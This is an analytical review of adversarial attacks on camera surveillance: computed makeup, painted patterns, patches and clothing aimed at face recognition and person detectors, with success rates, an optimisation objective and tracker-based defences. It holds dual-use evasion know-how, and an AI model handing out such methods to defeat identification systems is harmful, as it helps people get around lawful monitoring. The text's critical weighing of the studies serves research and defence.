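When a detector misses a face, the system can't raise an identity alert, however good its recognition model is. If the detector finds the face but the recognition model can't match it, the system still has a picture labelled "unknown", which an operator can keep and search again later with better software or a longer watchlist. The video of an undetected person also remains, but somebody would first have to find the face in it, either by eye or with another detector.

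A system can also identify someone even if the detector finds their face in only a few frames. In the 90 cm video, the detector found the face in 19 frames. If 7 of those fell within ten consecutive frames and the recognition model matched all 7, the corridor system's rule would count the person as identified. An attack on the detector alone would not prevent those matches.

The consequences of evading detection depend on what the camera controls. A watchlist camera in a corridor does nothing when it detects no face, which suits the wearer. An entrance or payment system usually refuses access or payment, so evading detection doesn't help someone who needs its approval. In response to Ma and colleagues' patches, the payment app Alipay displayed "no face detected", and the surveillance system stopped measuring temperature.

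A face patch also leaves the body in view. Software that detects whole people could follow the wearer along the corridor and alert staff when somebody walks towards the camera for several seconds without a detectable face. Staff would have to tolerate false alarms from people who look down at a phone or wear a scarf, but the alerts would prompt them to look at the video. They get no such prompt when face recognition fails without an alert.

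Anyone watching the screen may notice the patches. Ma and colleagues accept this and say they focused on places without human observers. Recognising the wearer is harder. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people who compared faces with 10 pixels between the pupils were right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance, though their average confidence was 77%. At 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time. At about 9 metres, the example camera captures 10 pixels between the pupils, so an operator could send a guard after the wearer but should not try to name them.

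One pattern might also attack both the face detector and the recognition model. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) report success rates of up to 100% against the two together, in an analysis they call preliminary. This would be harder with a printed pattern, because the two models process it at different sizes. MTCNN's first network takes the face at about 12 pixels across and the recognition model at 112, so the same print would have to work both as a few coarse blotches and as a detailed picture.

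## Painted faces: one pattern followed from simulation to twenty people

Makeup and face paint put a computed pattern directly on the skin, without printing it on fabric, and can cover the forehead and the skin around the eyes, which a mask leaves bare. Two studies have each tested this on twenty people. In the 2021 study, computed makeup hid all twenty from two corridor cameras. But in the 2026 study, ten networks still recognised people wearing the strongest painted pattern in about 80% of comparisons on average.

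### Makeup in front of two corridor cameras

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, designed makeup for each participant that would look ordinary to a guard. Their software computed a heat map of the facial areas that most influenced FaceNet's output. The researchers added digital makeup there and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person in the picture. They used only everyday techniques and colours, and a makeup artist then copied the result onto the person's face.

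The corridor system used a different network, the 100-layer ArcFace from the mask test, so this was a black-box attack. One sentence in the paper describes ArcFace as the network used to design the makeup, which would make the attack white-box, but this is probably a mistake. The rest of the paper names FaceNet as the design network and gives an image size of 160 × 160 pixels for the design stage, whereas ArcFace takes 112 × 112.

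Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 walked along the corridor three times, once without makeup, once in random makeup and once in computed makeup. Two cameras filmed them from different angles and in different light. Each camera sent at most 1,280 kilobits a second at 10 frames a second, which leaves 16,000 bytes for each two-megapixel frame, or 0.06 bits per pixel. Few papers on other physical tests report such heavy compression. The similarity threshold was 0.42, a little stricter than the 0.38 in the mask test, and the system raised an alert after seven matching frames, apparently counted over both cameras.

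| Makeup | Recognition rate, women | Recognition rate, men | Recognition rate, all | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61% | 52.53% | 47.57% | 20 of 20 |
| Random | 31.69% | 35.78% | 33.73% | 19 of 20 |
| Computed | 0.90% | 1.53% | 1.22% | 0 of 20 |

Random makeup lowered the recognition rate by 14 percentage points but hid only one person. Computed makeup hid all twenty, and twelve of them didn't match in any frame. The man who came closest to being identified had published percentages that correspond to 6 matching frames out of 115, one short of an alert. With only twenty people tested, the true identification rate for computed makeup could still be as high as 14%.

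The random makeup was a fairly good control, because Guetta and colleagues made it at least as strong as the computed makeup. Its colourfulness score averaged 2.85, against 2.64 for the computed makeup. But they measured this on the digital pictures, and the artist may have applied one kind more heavily than the other.

The makeup did better than the fabric mask, whose wearers the system recognised in 5.72% of frames, even though the mask's designers had access to the network. One reason may be that the faces in the makeup test were harder to match from the start, since the recognition rate for bare faces in the mask test was 75%. The makeup was also tailored to each wearer, unlike the mask's universal pattern. Camera view made a large difference too. During a single walk without makeup, one man was matched in 46% of the frames from one camera and 75% of those from the other.

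### A pattern described by a few numbers

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg wanted one pattern for everybody, simple enough to paint by hand in a few minutes. The Luxembourg Army funded the research. Their patterns are either stripes or chevrons (nested V shapes). Colour, width and angle describe each pattern completely, so the software adjusts only a handful of numbers, compared with the 6,720 pixels of the Zolfi mask.

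The software lays the pattern half-transparently over the skin, but the calculation otherwise resembles the one for the mask. One version could use any colour, while the other had to stay close to a fixed palette that Borsukiewicz and colleagues intended for soldiers and others who must remain inconspicuous.

They tested ten networks, seven convolutional and three transformers. A convolutional network, such as ArcFace or FaceNet, combines neighbouring pixels with small sliding filters and builds up larger features layer by layer. A transformer cuts the picture into small squares and processes each one using information from all the others. The team computed patterns on four of the ten networks, with ten random starts on each, and looked for patterns that transferred well to the rest.

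They also tested how exactly a pattern has to be copied. Changes of at most 4 colour levels out of 255 and an angle of 2 altered accuracy by less than one percentage point on most networks, but by 4.3 points on the 100-layer network IResNet100 and 3.6 on the transformer TransFace. A person painting a curved cheek by hand would often make larger errors.

### From overlay to generated picture to real paint

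The first stage used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs of 5,749 people. The team laid the patterns over pictures of the 1,680 people with at least two photographs. For the second stage, they used GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, to redraw 92 pictures of 32 people with the pattern painted on. They expected the redrawn pattern to follow the shape of the face better than a flat overlay.

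In the third stage, three painters applied patterns to twenty people of varied ethnic backgrounds. The team photographed each person in five poses and at two distances, with a bare face, a random pattern, the strongest pattern overall and the best striped pattern from the restricted palette. That makes 800 of the 1,120 photographs. The other 320 would correspond to eight people photographed again in their own glasses.

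The strongest pattern was a chevron in free colours, computed on TransFace. The networks matched people wearing it in 29.2% of comparisons in the overlays, 26.2% in the generated pictures and 80.2% on real faces. The same real faces matched in 99.5% of comparisons without paint and 94.9% with the random pattern.

The overlay figure averages only four networks, while the other two average all ten. On those four networks alone, the results were 29.2%, 30.2% and 76.2%, so the jump at the last stage remains. The overlay figure is less certain because a separate table gives results for the best unrestricted chevron computed on TransFace that average 36% on the same four networks, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

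The next table compares the second and third stages for each network. Two of the 50-layer networks were trained on computer-generated faces instead of photographs.

| Network | Type | Random pattern, generated | Random pattern, real paint | Strongest pattern, generated | Strongest pattern, real paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 88.9% | 99.0% | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 76.2% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
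| EdgeFace | Transformer | 94.1% | 98.4% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 91.9% | 98.5% | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 95.4% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 90.2% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet50, IDiff-Face data | Convolutional | 84.4% | 90.7% | 36.5% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50, SFace data | Convolutional | 88.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace data | Convolutional | 84.4% | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
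| FaceNet, VGGFace2 data | Convolutional | 85.7% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| Average | | 88.0% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

IResNet100 has the same basic design as the network used in both corridor tests. It failed to match nearly nine out of ten painted faces in the generated pictures, but only one in twenty when the paint was on real faces.

The results for random patterns suggest that the image generator caused part of this gap. On the overlays, IResNet100's accuracy averaged 99.2% across a hundred random patterns, close to the 98.4% for real random paint. In the generated pictures, its accuracy was only 76.2% with the same pattern and 58.1% with a second random one. When GPT-5.2 redrew faces without adding any pattern, accuracy stayed at 99.0%. The generator may therefore have altered the faces themselves while adding the paint.

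Image quality also changed between the stages. LFW photographs vary in quality, while the team photographed its participants in good, even light. The study reports no test with the pattern overlaid on the participants' own photographs, which would have separated the effect of better pictures from the effect of real paint.

### Did the simulation at least rank the patterns?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that their simulations exaggerate the effect but generally rank patterns and networks correctly. So far this holds for patterns. The free chevron did best in both the generated pictures and the physical test, followed by the restricted stripes and then the random pattern. But three patterns would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

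The chevron's advantage over the stripes also almost disappeared on real faces. In the generated pictures, accuracy was 26.2% with the chevron and 69.3% with the stripes. On real faces, it was 80.2% and 82.8%, and the stripes lowered accuracy slightly more than the chevron on three of the ten networks. The simulation had suggested a far larger benefit from the free colours. The second-best pattern in the simulation used the restricted palette and had an accuracy of 45.3%, but the team never painted it.

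The ranking of the networks carried over much less well from generated pictures to real faces. IResNet100 went from eighth of ten to second, and IResNet18 from sixth to first. For the strongest pattern, the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.4, where 1 means identical orders and 0 is the average for unrelated ones. The simulation would therefore be an unreliable guide for an operator choosing a network that resists paint.

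### Similarity that fell but stayed above the threshold

To explain the weak result on real faces, the team looked at the similarity scores as well as the decisions. The paint clearly lowered the median similarity between photographs of the same person, but scores often stayed above the threshold. Suppose two photographs of a bare face score 0.80, a painted one scores 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40. The pattern has removed more than a third of the similarity, but the system still recognises the person.

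How often paint succeeds depends heavily on the match threshold. The team set each network's threshold on the day, using photographs of the participants without paint. With only twenty people and clear pictures, a wide range of thresholds may have told them apart equally well. If photographs of different people never scored above 0.30 and unpainted photographs of the same person never scored below 0.65, thresholds of 0.35 and 0.60 would both sort every unpainted pair correctly. But a painted face that scored 0.50 would match at a threshold of 0.35 and fail to match at 0.60.

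The study gives neither the thresholds nor their false acceptance rates for this stage. The survey *Face De-Identification* lists, among other gaps in research on physical methods, a lack of tests across different systems and at different thresholds. Borsukiewicz and colleagues do much to fill the first gap by testing ten networks on the same faces. They could narrow the second without new photographs by publishing accuracy at several thresholds.

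People wearing glasses matched 1.88 percentage points more often on average, on every network except the two FaceNets. The frames may have hidden some of the paint, though the study doesn't test this.

### Older and newer networks

The two FaceNet models were the easiest to fool with real paint, as FaceNet had been with the forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues. Older networks seem to perform poorly when anything covers part of the face. The plain grey rectangle that rarely fooled ArcFace in their digital tests fooled FaceNet in 15.9% of cases and SphereFace, another older network, in 29.4%. A success against FaceNet is therefore poor evidence that a pattern would work on a recent system.

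Borsukiewicz and colleagues also conclude that transformers resist these attacks significantly better than convolutional networks. In the generated pictures, all three transformers beat all seven convolutional networks. On real faces, however, the two best results came from convolutional networks, and the older FaceNets and the networks trained on synthetic faces lowered the convolutional average.

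Four of the networks were trained on the same photo collection, Glint360K, which makes them easier to compare. With the strongest pattern on real faces, the convolutional networks reached 97.2%, 80.1% and 95.0%, and the transformer fell within that range at 90.7%. Size doesn't explain the order either, because the smallest network, with 18 layers, did best and the one with 50 layers did worst. The strongest pattern was computed on that same transformer, which may have lowered its score.

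Earlier results are similarly mixed. In *Face Transformer for Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2021) compared transformers with a 100-layer convolutional network of similar size, trained on the same photographs. They performed about equally on ordinary photographs. On photographs with adversarial noise computed on convolutional networks, the transformers were right 70% to 75% of the time and the convolutional network 65%. But the transformers lost more accuracy than the convolutional network when parts of the face were blanked out.

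A mask or thick paint covers the face and carries a pattern, so a transformer might handle one of these better than a convolutional network and the other worse. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, adds that early claims of their robustness often compared large, heavily trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. It also reports that attacks made for one type transfer poorly to the other. The Luxembourg paint is a partial exception, since its pattern was computed on a transformer but had its strongest effect on the FaceNets.

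### Good pictures, poor pictures and strict thresholds

The team argues that clear, evenly lit photographs made its test harder for the attacker than everyday pictures would have. It cites Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), whose *Lights, Camera, Matching* compared police-style portraits of women. Choosing pairs with similar or better lighting raised the average similarity by at most 5.9% for white women and 3.7% for Black women. These portraits already had controlled lighting, so the effect could be larger on a street, but the study doesn't measure that.

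Low resolution alone may have little effect on recognition until the face is very small. In *Peepers & Pixels*, an ArcFace model with a threshold set for one false match in 10,000 comparisons matched all pairs of the same person with 15 pixels between the eyes, and 96.9% of them with 10. Real surveillance video has other faults too, and *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports a police test that shows their combined effect. The 401 volunteers walked normally through a crowd, some in hats or sunglasses. The hit rate was 89% overall and ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and day.

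To estimate roughly how much this starting point could matter, suppose the similarity scores for bare, randomly painted and strongest-pattern faces follow bell curves of equal width. The first column of results gives the real averages from Luxembourg. The other columns show what would happen if all scores fell, or the threshold rose, until bare faces matched as often as in the police test or the makeup corridor.

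| Face | Luxembourg photographs | Bare faces as in the police test | Bare faces as in the makeup corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 99.5% | 89% | 48% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 61% | 16% |
| Strongest pattern | 80.2% | 31% | 4% |

So a pattern that hides few people in a studio could hide most of them in worse pictures. The last column comes close to the 1.22% for computed makeup, so poor pictures might explain much of the difference between the two studies. But the model is crude. It predicts 16% for random paint, while random makeup in the corridor left 34% recognised. It treats ten very different networks as one, and the police figure counts people walking past, not single photographs. Scores would probably also vary more on a street, which would reduce the effect of the paint.

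Poor image quality can also weaken the pattern, although broad stripes should lose less than fine detail. In both studies the wearers had fresh makeup or paint, so neither shows what sweat or a few hours of wear would do. Nobody wearing the Luxembourg patterns walked past a CCTV camera.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect the paint to work better in systems with stricter thresholds, such as searches through very large collections of faces. The direction is right, as it was for the mask. But a stricter threshold would have shrunk the computed mask pattern's lead over plain masks, while the paint pattern's lead over random paint would first grow from 15 percentage points to 30 in the middle column, then shrink to 12 in the last.

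Their direct evidence for this is anecdotal. Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing a computed pattern, and the team suspects a strict threshold was the cause. But Face ID doesn't rely only on an ordinary picture, so the failures may have had another cause. The team doesn't report how many people tried, or whether the random pattern had the same effect.

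An operator could try to catch more painted faces by lowering the threshold, but this would soon cause false alerts. The police system produced no false alerts at a threshold of 61 or higher, even with 180,000 faces on the watchlist. At 50, with 18,000 faces, the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded one in 1,000 passers-by, the limit official guidance suggests for most uses. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns users and vendors against focusing too much on the share of people recognised, because false alerts can become too numerous to manage.

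Bright chevrons would also attract attention from people nearby, which the 2021 makeup was designed to avoid. Borsukiewicz and colleagues present their patterns as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive and accept that covering the face would hide a person better in most situations.

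## Clothing patterns and the public tests of 2026

Designers of masks, makeup and face paint against recognition want the software to find a face but fail to identify it. Most patterned clothing instead targets the person detector, which draws a box around every human body in a frame. A camera system can run both face recognition and a person detector. If a woman's shirt hides her body from the person detector, software that searches the whole frame for faces can still identify her by her bare face. The shirt would protect her from recognition only if the system looked for faces solely inside the boxes around bodies.

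Person detectors also work at much longer range than face recognition. With an 88° lens and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a face 30 metres away is about 5 pixels across, too few to recognise anyone. A person 1.7 metres tall at the same distance is about 56 pixels tall, which can be enough for software to count people, follow them and raise an alarm.

### How a pattern hides a body

Many surveillance cameras run some version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of freely available detectors. A YOLO network proposes many overlapping boxes and scores each one. In several versions, the score is the estimated chance that the box contains an object, multiplied by the chance that the object is a person. If those chances are 0.9 and 0.95, the box scores 0.86. If a clothing pattern lowers the first to 0.4, the score falls to 0.38, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports a person.

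The attacker has to suppress every box that fits the wearer. If nine boxes fall below the threshold and a tenth stays at 0.6, the software still finds her. A common version of the calculation therefore targets the highest score:

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\max_{b \in B} s_b\big(t(x,p)\big)\right] + \lambda\, TV(p)$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *x* a photograph of a person, *t* a random set of viewing conditions, and *s*<sub>b</sub> the score of box *b* among all the boxes *B* on that person. The last term is the same penalty on abrupt colour changes used for the Zolfi mask. The formula no longer includes the stored embedding, because the software no longer compares the wearer with anyone.

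### The 2019 patch and the 2020 T-shirt

In April 2019 Biometric Update reported on a patch by Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium. The patch was a colourful printed square on cardboard, held in front of the body. In digital tests, the YOLOv2 detector still found about 26% of the people it had found without the patch, compared with 87% when the square contained random noise. The researchers demonstrated the physical patch in a video but gave no success rate for it.

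Unlike cardboard, a shirt stretches and folds. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues filmed a moving shirt, tracked how its surface deformed, and applied the same deformations to candidate patterns while calculating the final design. Their T-shirt hid people from YOLOv2 in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. The best earlier physical method reached 18%. Simulating the cloth evidently helped a great deal, but the success rate was still almost a quarter lower when the pattern was printed and worn.

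*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2020) measured how well patterns computed against single detectors or groups of detectors transferred to other detectors, photo collections and types of object. It tested posters and clothes as well as digital patches.

### Other cameras and longer distances

A researcher at Two Six Technologies describes how misleading simulations can be. One design used duct tape in seven colours. In simulation, software attached two-inch squares to fixed points on the body and kept selecting the squares with the most effect until the detector no longer found the person. The real tape failed in test photographs, as did a second design. The simulations had not captured body contours, viewing angles or shadows.

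Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built the REAP benchmark in 2023 to make digital tests more realistic. It uses more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs and records the perspective and lighting of each, so that software can add a patch that matches the scene. Patches did less damage than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler simulations did not predict success under these conditions. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite REAP to support their call for tests with several cameras and distances. However, REAP contains no clothing, and its patches were never printed.

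Before a detector receives a picture, the camera's image processor also changes it. The processor adjusts the colour balance, contrast and sharpness of the raw sensor data, and each manufacturer does this differently. In 2024 Hui Wei and colleagues trained a network to imitate an image processor with adjustable settings. While one part of their software improved the patch, another searched for the camera settings that weakened it most. The patch hid people from detection in images from two cameras and four smartphones. Six devices are a much better test than one, but they don't cover the compression and poor light of a typical CCTV installation.

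Patterns also lose detail with distance. A stripe 2 cm wide covers about six pixels of the 4-megapixel example camera's image at 5 metres and less than one at 30 metres. Larger blocks remain visible at a distance but may be less effective at close range. To address this, Zhi Cheng and colleagues developed the full-distance attack in 2024, which simulates more accurately how a camera captures a distant pattern and changes the calculation to reduce the conflict between near and far views. Their physical tests covered three kinds of detector, including YOLOv5.

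### A black T-shirt that reveals its pattern when heated

Bright patterns attract attention, and ordinary ink does little against a thermal camera, which records heat. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, tried to solve both problems with one shirt. Its coating of heat-sensitive dye looks black until thin, battery-powered heating pads turn it transparent and expose a coloured pattern underneath. The warm pads also form a shape that thermal cameras can see.

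Long and colleagues first searched for a pad shape that would hide people from a detector for thermal images. They then kept that shape and calculated colours to fool a detector for ordinary pictures, simulating changes in rotation, brightness, blur and size. The table compares their digital success rates, meaning the share of previously detected people whom the detector missed, with those of the 2019 method and an earlier thermal method.

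| Detector | Visible, 2019 method | Visible, new pattern | Thermal, earlier method | Thermal, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.6% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 31.4% | 49.9% | 75.1% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.7% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 25.2% | 38.4% | 65.8% | 80.2% |

The 2019 method does far worse here than it did against YOLOv2. Long and colleagues used later detectors, trained them further on similar pictures, and limited each patch to 30% of the person's body area. Any of these differences could explain the drop.

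The visible pattern is also the new shirt's weak point. A system that raises an alarm when either camera detects a person fails only if both cameras miss her. If the misses were independent, the shirt would evade both cameras about 46% of the time against YOLOv3 and 31% against DETR. These are rough estimates because the visible and thermal figures come from different photo collections.

For the physical tests, Long and colleagues printed the ten best digital patches on extra-large T-shirts, each with a pattern of at most 50 × 50 cm on the front. They filmed wearers in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street with a DJI Matrice 4T, a drone with visible and thermal cameras. In the published example, the detectors' confidence was 0.84 and 0.85 before heating and below 0.4 afterwards. The comparison is well controlled because the person and the shirt stayed the same, but a system with a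 confidence threshold of 0.3 might still have detected him.

The abstract gives a physical success rate above 80%. The results section shows example frames from the physical tests but does not include the number of people or frames behind that percentage. A worn shirt reaching 80% in visible light would be surprising, since the digital version reached at most 54%. Selecting the ten best patches or using a larger pattern relative to the body may have raised the rate, or the figure may rely heavily on the thermal results. The 80% figure therefore can't be used as the shirt's success rate against ordinary CCTV.

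The clothing worked up to 30 metres from the camera and up to 35° from straight ahead. Beyond 30 metres the coloured pattern became too small and blurred, though the thermal one still worked. If a man walks along a straight path that passes 5 metres to the side of a camera, he stays within 35° of facing it until he is about 7 metres from drawing level with it. At walking pace he would have about 16 seconds of cover, and he would lose it when the camera's view of him is clearest.

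The pattern starts to appear after 30 seconds of heating and is complete after 50, so the wearer would have to switch the heating on well before reaching the camera. The dye loses its colour between 28 and 32 °C, so on a hot day the pattern might appear even with the heating off.

### noRecognition and the car at Def Con

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity executive in Kansas City, presented a project called noRecognition. As TechSpot describes it, his software shows a generated pattern to detection models, alters the pattern if they still recognise what it covers, and tries again. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he has run 31.7 million of these tests, all digital. That total is little evidence of how well a printed pattern works, because a search that long will find patterns suited to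 the models and simulations it uses, whether or not they work on cloth.

According to TechSpot, Swearingen says his patterns can defeat all 11 models he tested. He told Fast Company Middle East that beating any one model is a solved problem, but that he is still looking for a single pattern that works across many. Both statements can be true if different patterns beat different models. Separate patterns are of limited use, though, because a person can wear only one shirt at a time and rarely knows which model a camera runs.

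According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio blog's account of the project's research page, five of the models detect people, four detect faces, and two, ArcFace and FaceNet, recognise faces. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. In simulation, full-coverage clothing hid people from that detector in 148 of 240 evaluations (61.7%) and from YOLOv5 in 90%.

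The 240 evaluations used people who had not been part of the calculation, which is good practice. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts the black garment's success rate. But hamradio.my does not give the black garment's rate for the 61.7% result, so the pattern's own contribution is unknown.

Previewing Swearingen's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Price writes in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* that Swearingen tests the same model architectures used in products from Clearview AI, Axon and Palantir. Two networks with the same architecture can have different internal values because their makers trained them differently. In Tong and colleagues' digital mask tests, attackers who knew only the architecture did clearly worse than those who also knew the training photographs. Success against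 a published ArcFace network is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on a company's own version.

In the best-known physical test, Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates across the United States. TechSpot quotes him as saying "We proved it was effective". Bitdefender reported that the detection software logged nothing, although the wheels had caused difficulty.

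Donut Media's video, which appeared in September, showed more complicated results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said it would save a picture only if its confidence was 75% or above. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

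The test succeeded against a commercial camera, but under much narrower conditions than the August reports suggested. Covering the windows also removes one of the features that make a car look like a car, so without a run in a plain wrap over the same surfaces, nobody can tell how much the pattern contributed. Carscoops doesn't give the number of passes, so the test shows that this can happen once, but not how often. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) likewise describes the project's results as promising but with significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

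A buyer of the clothing can also learn very little from the car. The range includes T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and a neck gaiter, and each item has a pattern generated for one person, so a test of one shirt doesn't show how well another works. Swearingen also keeps his strongest patterns off his website so that camera companies can't train their software on them, which makes independent testing harder. His crowdfunding campaign had a goal of $5,000. By the end of August it had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

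The neck gaiter is the only item in the range that resembles a face mask, since a wearer could pull it up over the nose. No physical test of it against face recognition appears to have been published. Price's preview described a planned live stage demonstration with a printed pattern and ten models, but such a demonstration doesn't give a success rate. A proper test would resemble the corridor test of the Zolfi mask, with a plain gaiter for comparison.

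### Simon Weckert's shirt and the clothes on sale

The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. These are the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. Koebler (2026) tried the shirt for the news site 404 Media in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. He stood in front of a camera running YOLO, which drew a green box around him labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt, with its blurry green and pink shapes, in front of himself, and came back when he took it away.

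Koebler repeated the comparison on the spot, so the shirt clearly affected the detection. But he held the shirt up instead of wearing it, which makes the test more like the one with the cardboard patch in 2019. A shirt held in front of the body also covers part of the outline and perhaps the arms, and Koebler describes no trial with an ordinary shirt for comparison. The camera belonged to Weckert, who had designed the pattern against YOLO.

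The police do not disclose which software they use, so Weckert says he can't be certain that the shirt works at the station. He plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. Someone who buys a shirt for the current version would have to find out when the camera's operator updates the software, and the operator has no reason to announce it.

In the Guardian article *‘Adversarial clothing’*, Hill (2026) quotes Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, who thinks adversarial clothing could be close to going mainstream. The experts in the article caution that the effect depends on the surveillance system and the conditions. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reports that European designers are also trying infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories.

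The security writer Bruce Schneier worries that most adversarial clothing is security theatre. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) quotes a commentator named Bell, who says that "none of these products are tried and tested" but values them as a visible sign of resistance. A shirt can work as a protest without fooling any camera, but Schneier is concerned about people who rely on it to hide. He adds that even a tested pattern may fail after a software update. The academic patterns have been tested more than Bell's remark might suggest, but the results apply only to the particular patterns and detectors tested, not to a shop's own design.

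### Why a missed frame is rarely enough

Many surveillance systems follow people from frame to frame. A typical tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame and links the prediction to the nearest matching detection box. If the detector misses someone, the tracker keeps that person's track open for a while. If the person reappears close to the predicted position, the tracker continues the same track, and the system may treat the gap like a brief obstruction by a pillar.

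The table shows what happens to a wearer who spends ten seconds in view, and to one whom the tracker is already following. In this hypothetical example, the tracker starts a new track after three detections in a row and drops a track after 30 frames without one. The camera records 25 frames a second, and the pattern has the same chance of working in every frame.

| Frames in which the pattern hides the wearer | Chance of a new track within 10 seconds | Chance that the next 30 frames all miss a person already tracked |
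|---|---|---|
| 57%, as with the 2020 T-shirt | Over 99.9% | Under one in a million |
| 61.7%, as in the noRecognition simulation | Over 99.9% | Under one in a million |
| 95% | 3% | 21% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 74% |

A pattern that hides its wearer in more than half of all frames therefore gives almost no protection from this tracker. One that hides its wearer in 95% of frames works well for someone the camera has never detected, but much less well for someone it is already following. The heated shirt would have to be fully active before its wearer came into view, because a tracker that had already detected him would probably keep tracking him.

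As in the corridor test, successive frames resemble each other, so real results will differ from the table. If a woman turns sideways and her pattern stops working for half a second, the detector may find her in a dozen frames in a row, which is more than enough to start a track. She can also go undetected for long stretches while she faces the camera.

Some designers now calculate patterns for whole video sequences. Zhou (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, reports that printed garments reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. The abstract gives no rates, so the result can't be entered in the table. Other attacks try to make the tracker swap two people's identities, which could send an operator after the wrong person even if the detector finds everybody.

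Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that operators check for tracks that break suspiciously and for people who appear in the thermal image but not in the visible one. Software may also be able to detect the patterns themselves. *APRICOT*, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, found that software could flag such patches effectively, even as general anomalies, without prior knowledge of the attack. Patterned clothing is harder to judge, because the software would also have to ignore ordinary clothes with bold prints.
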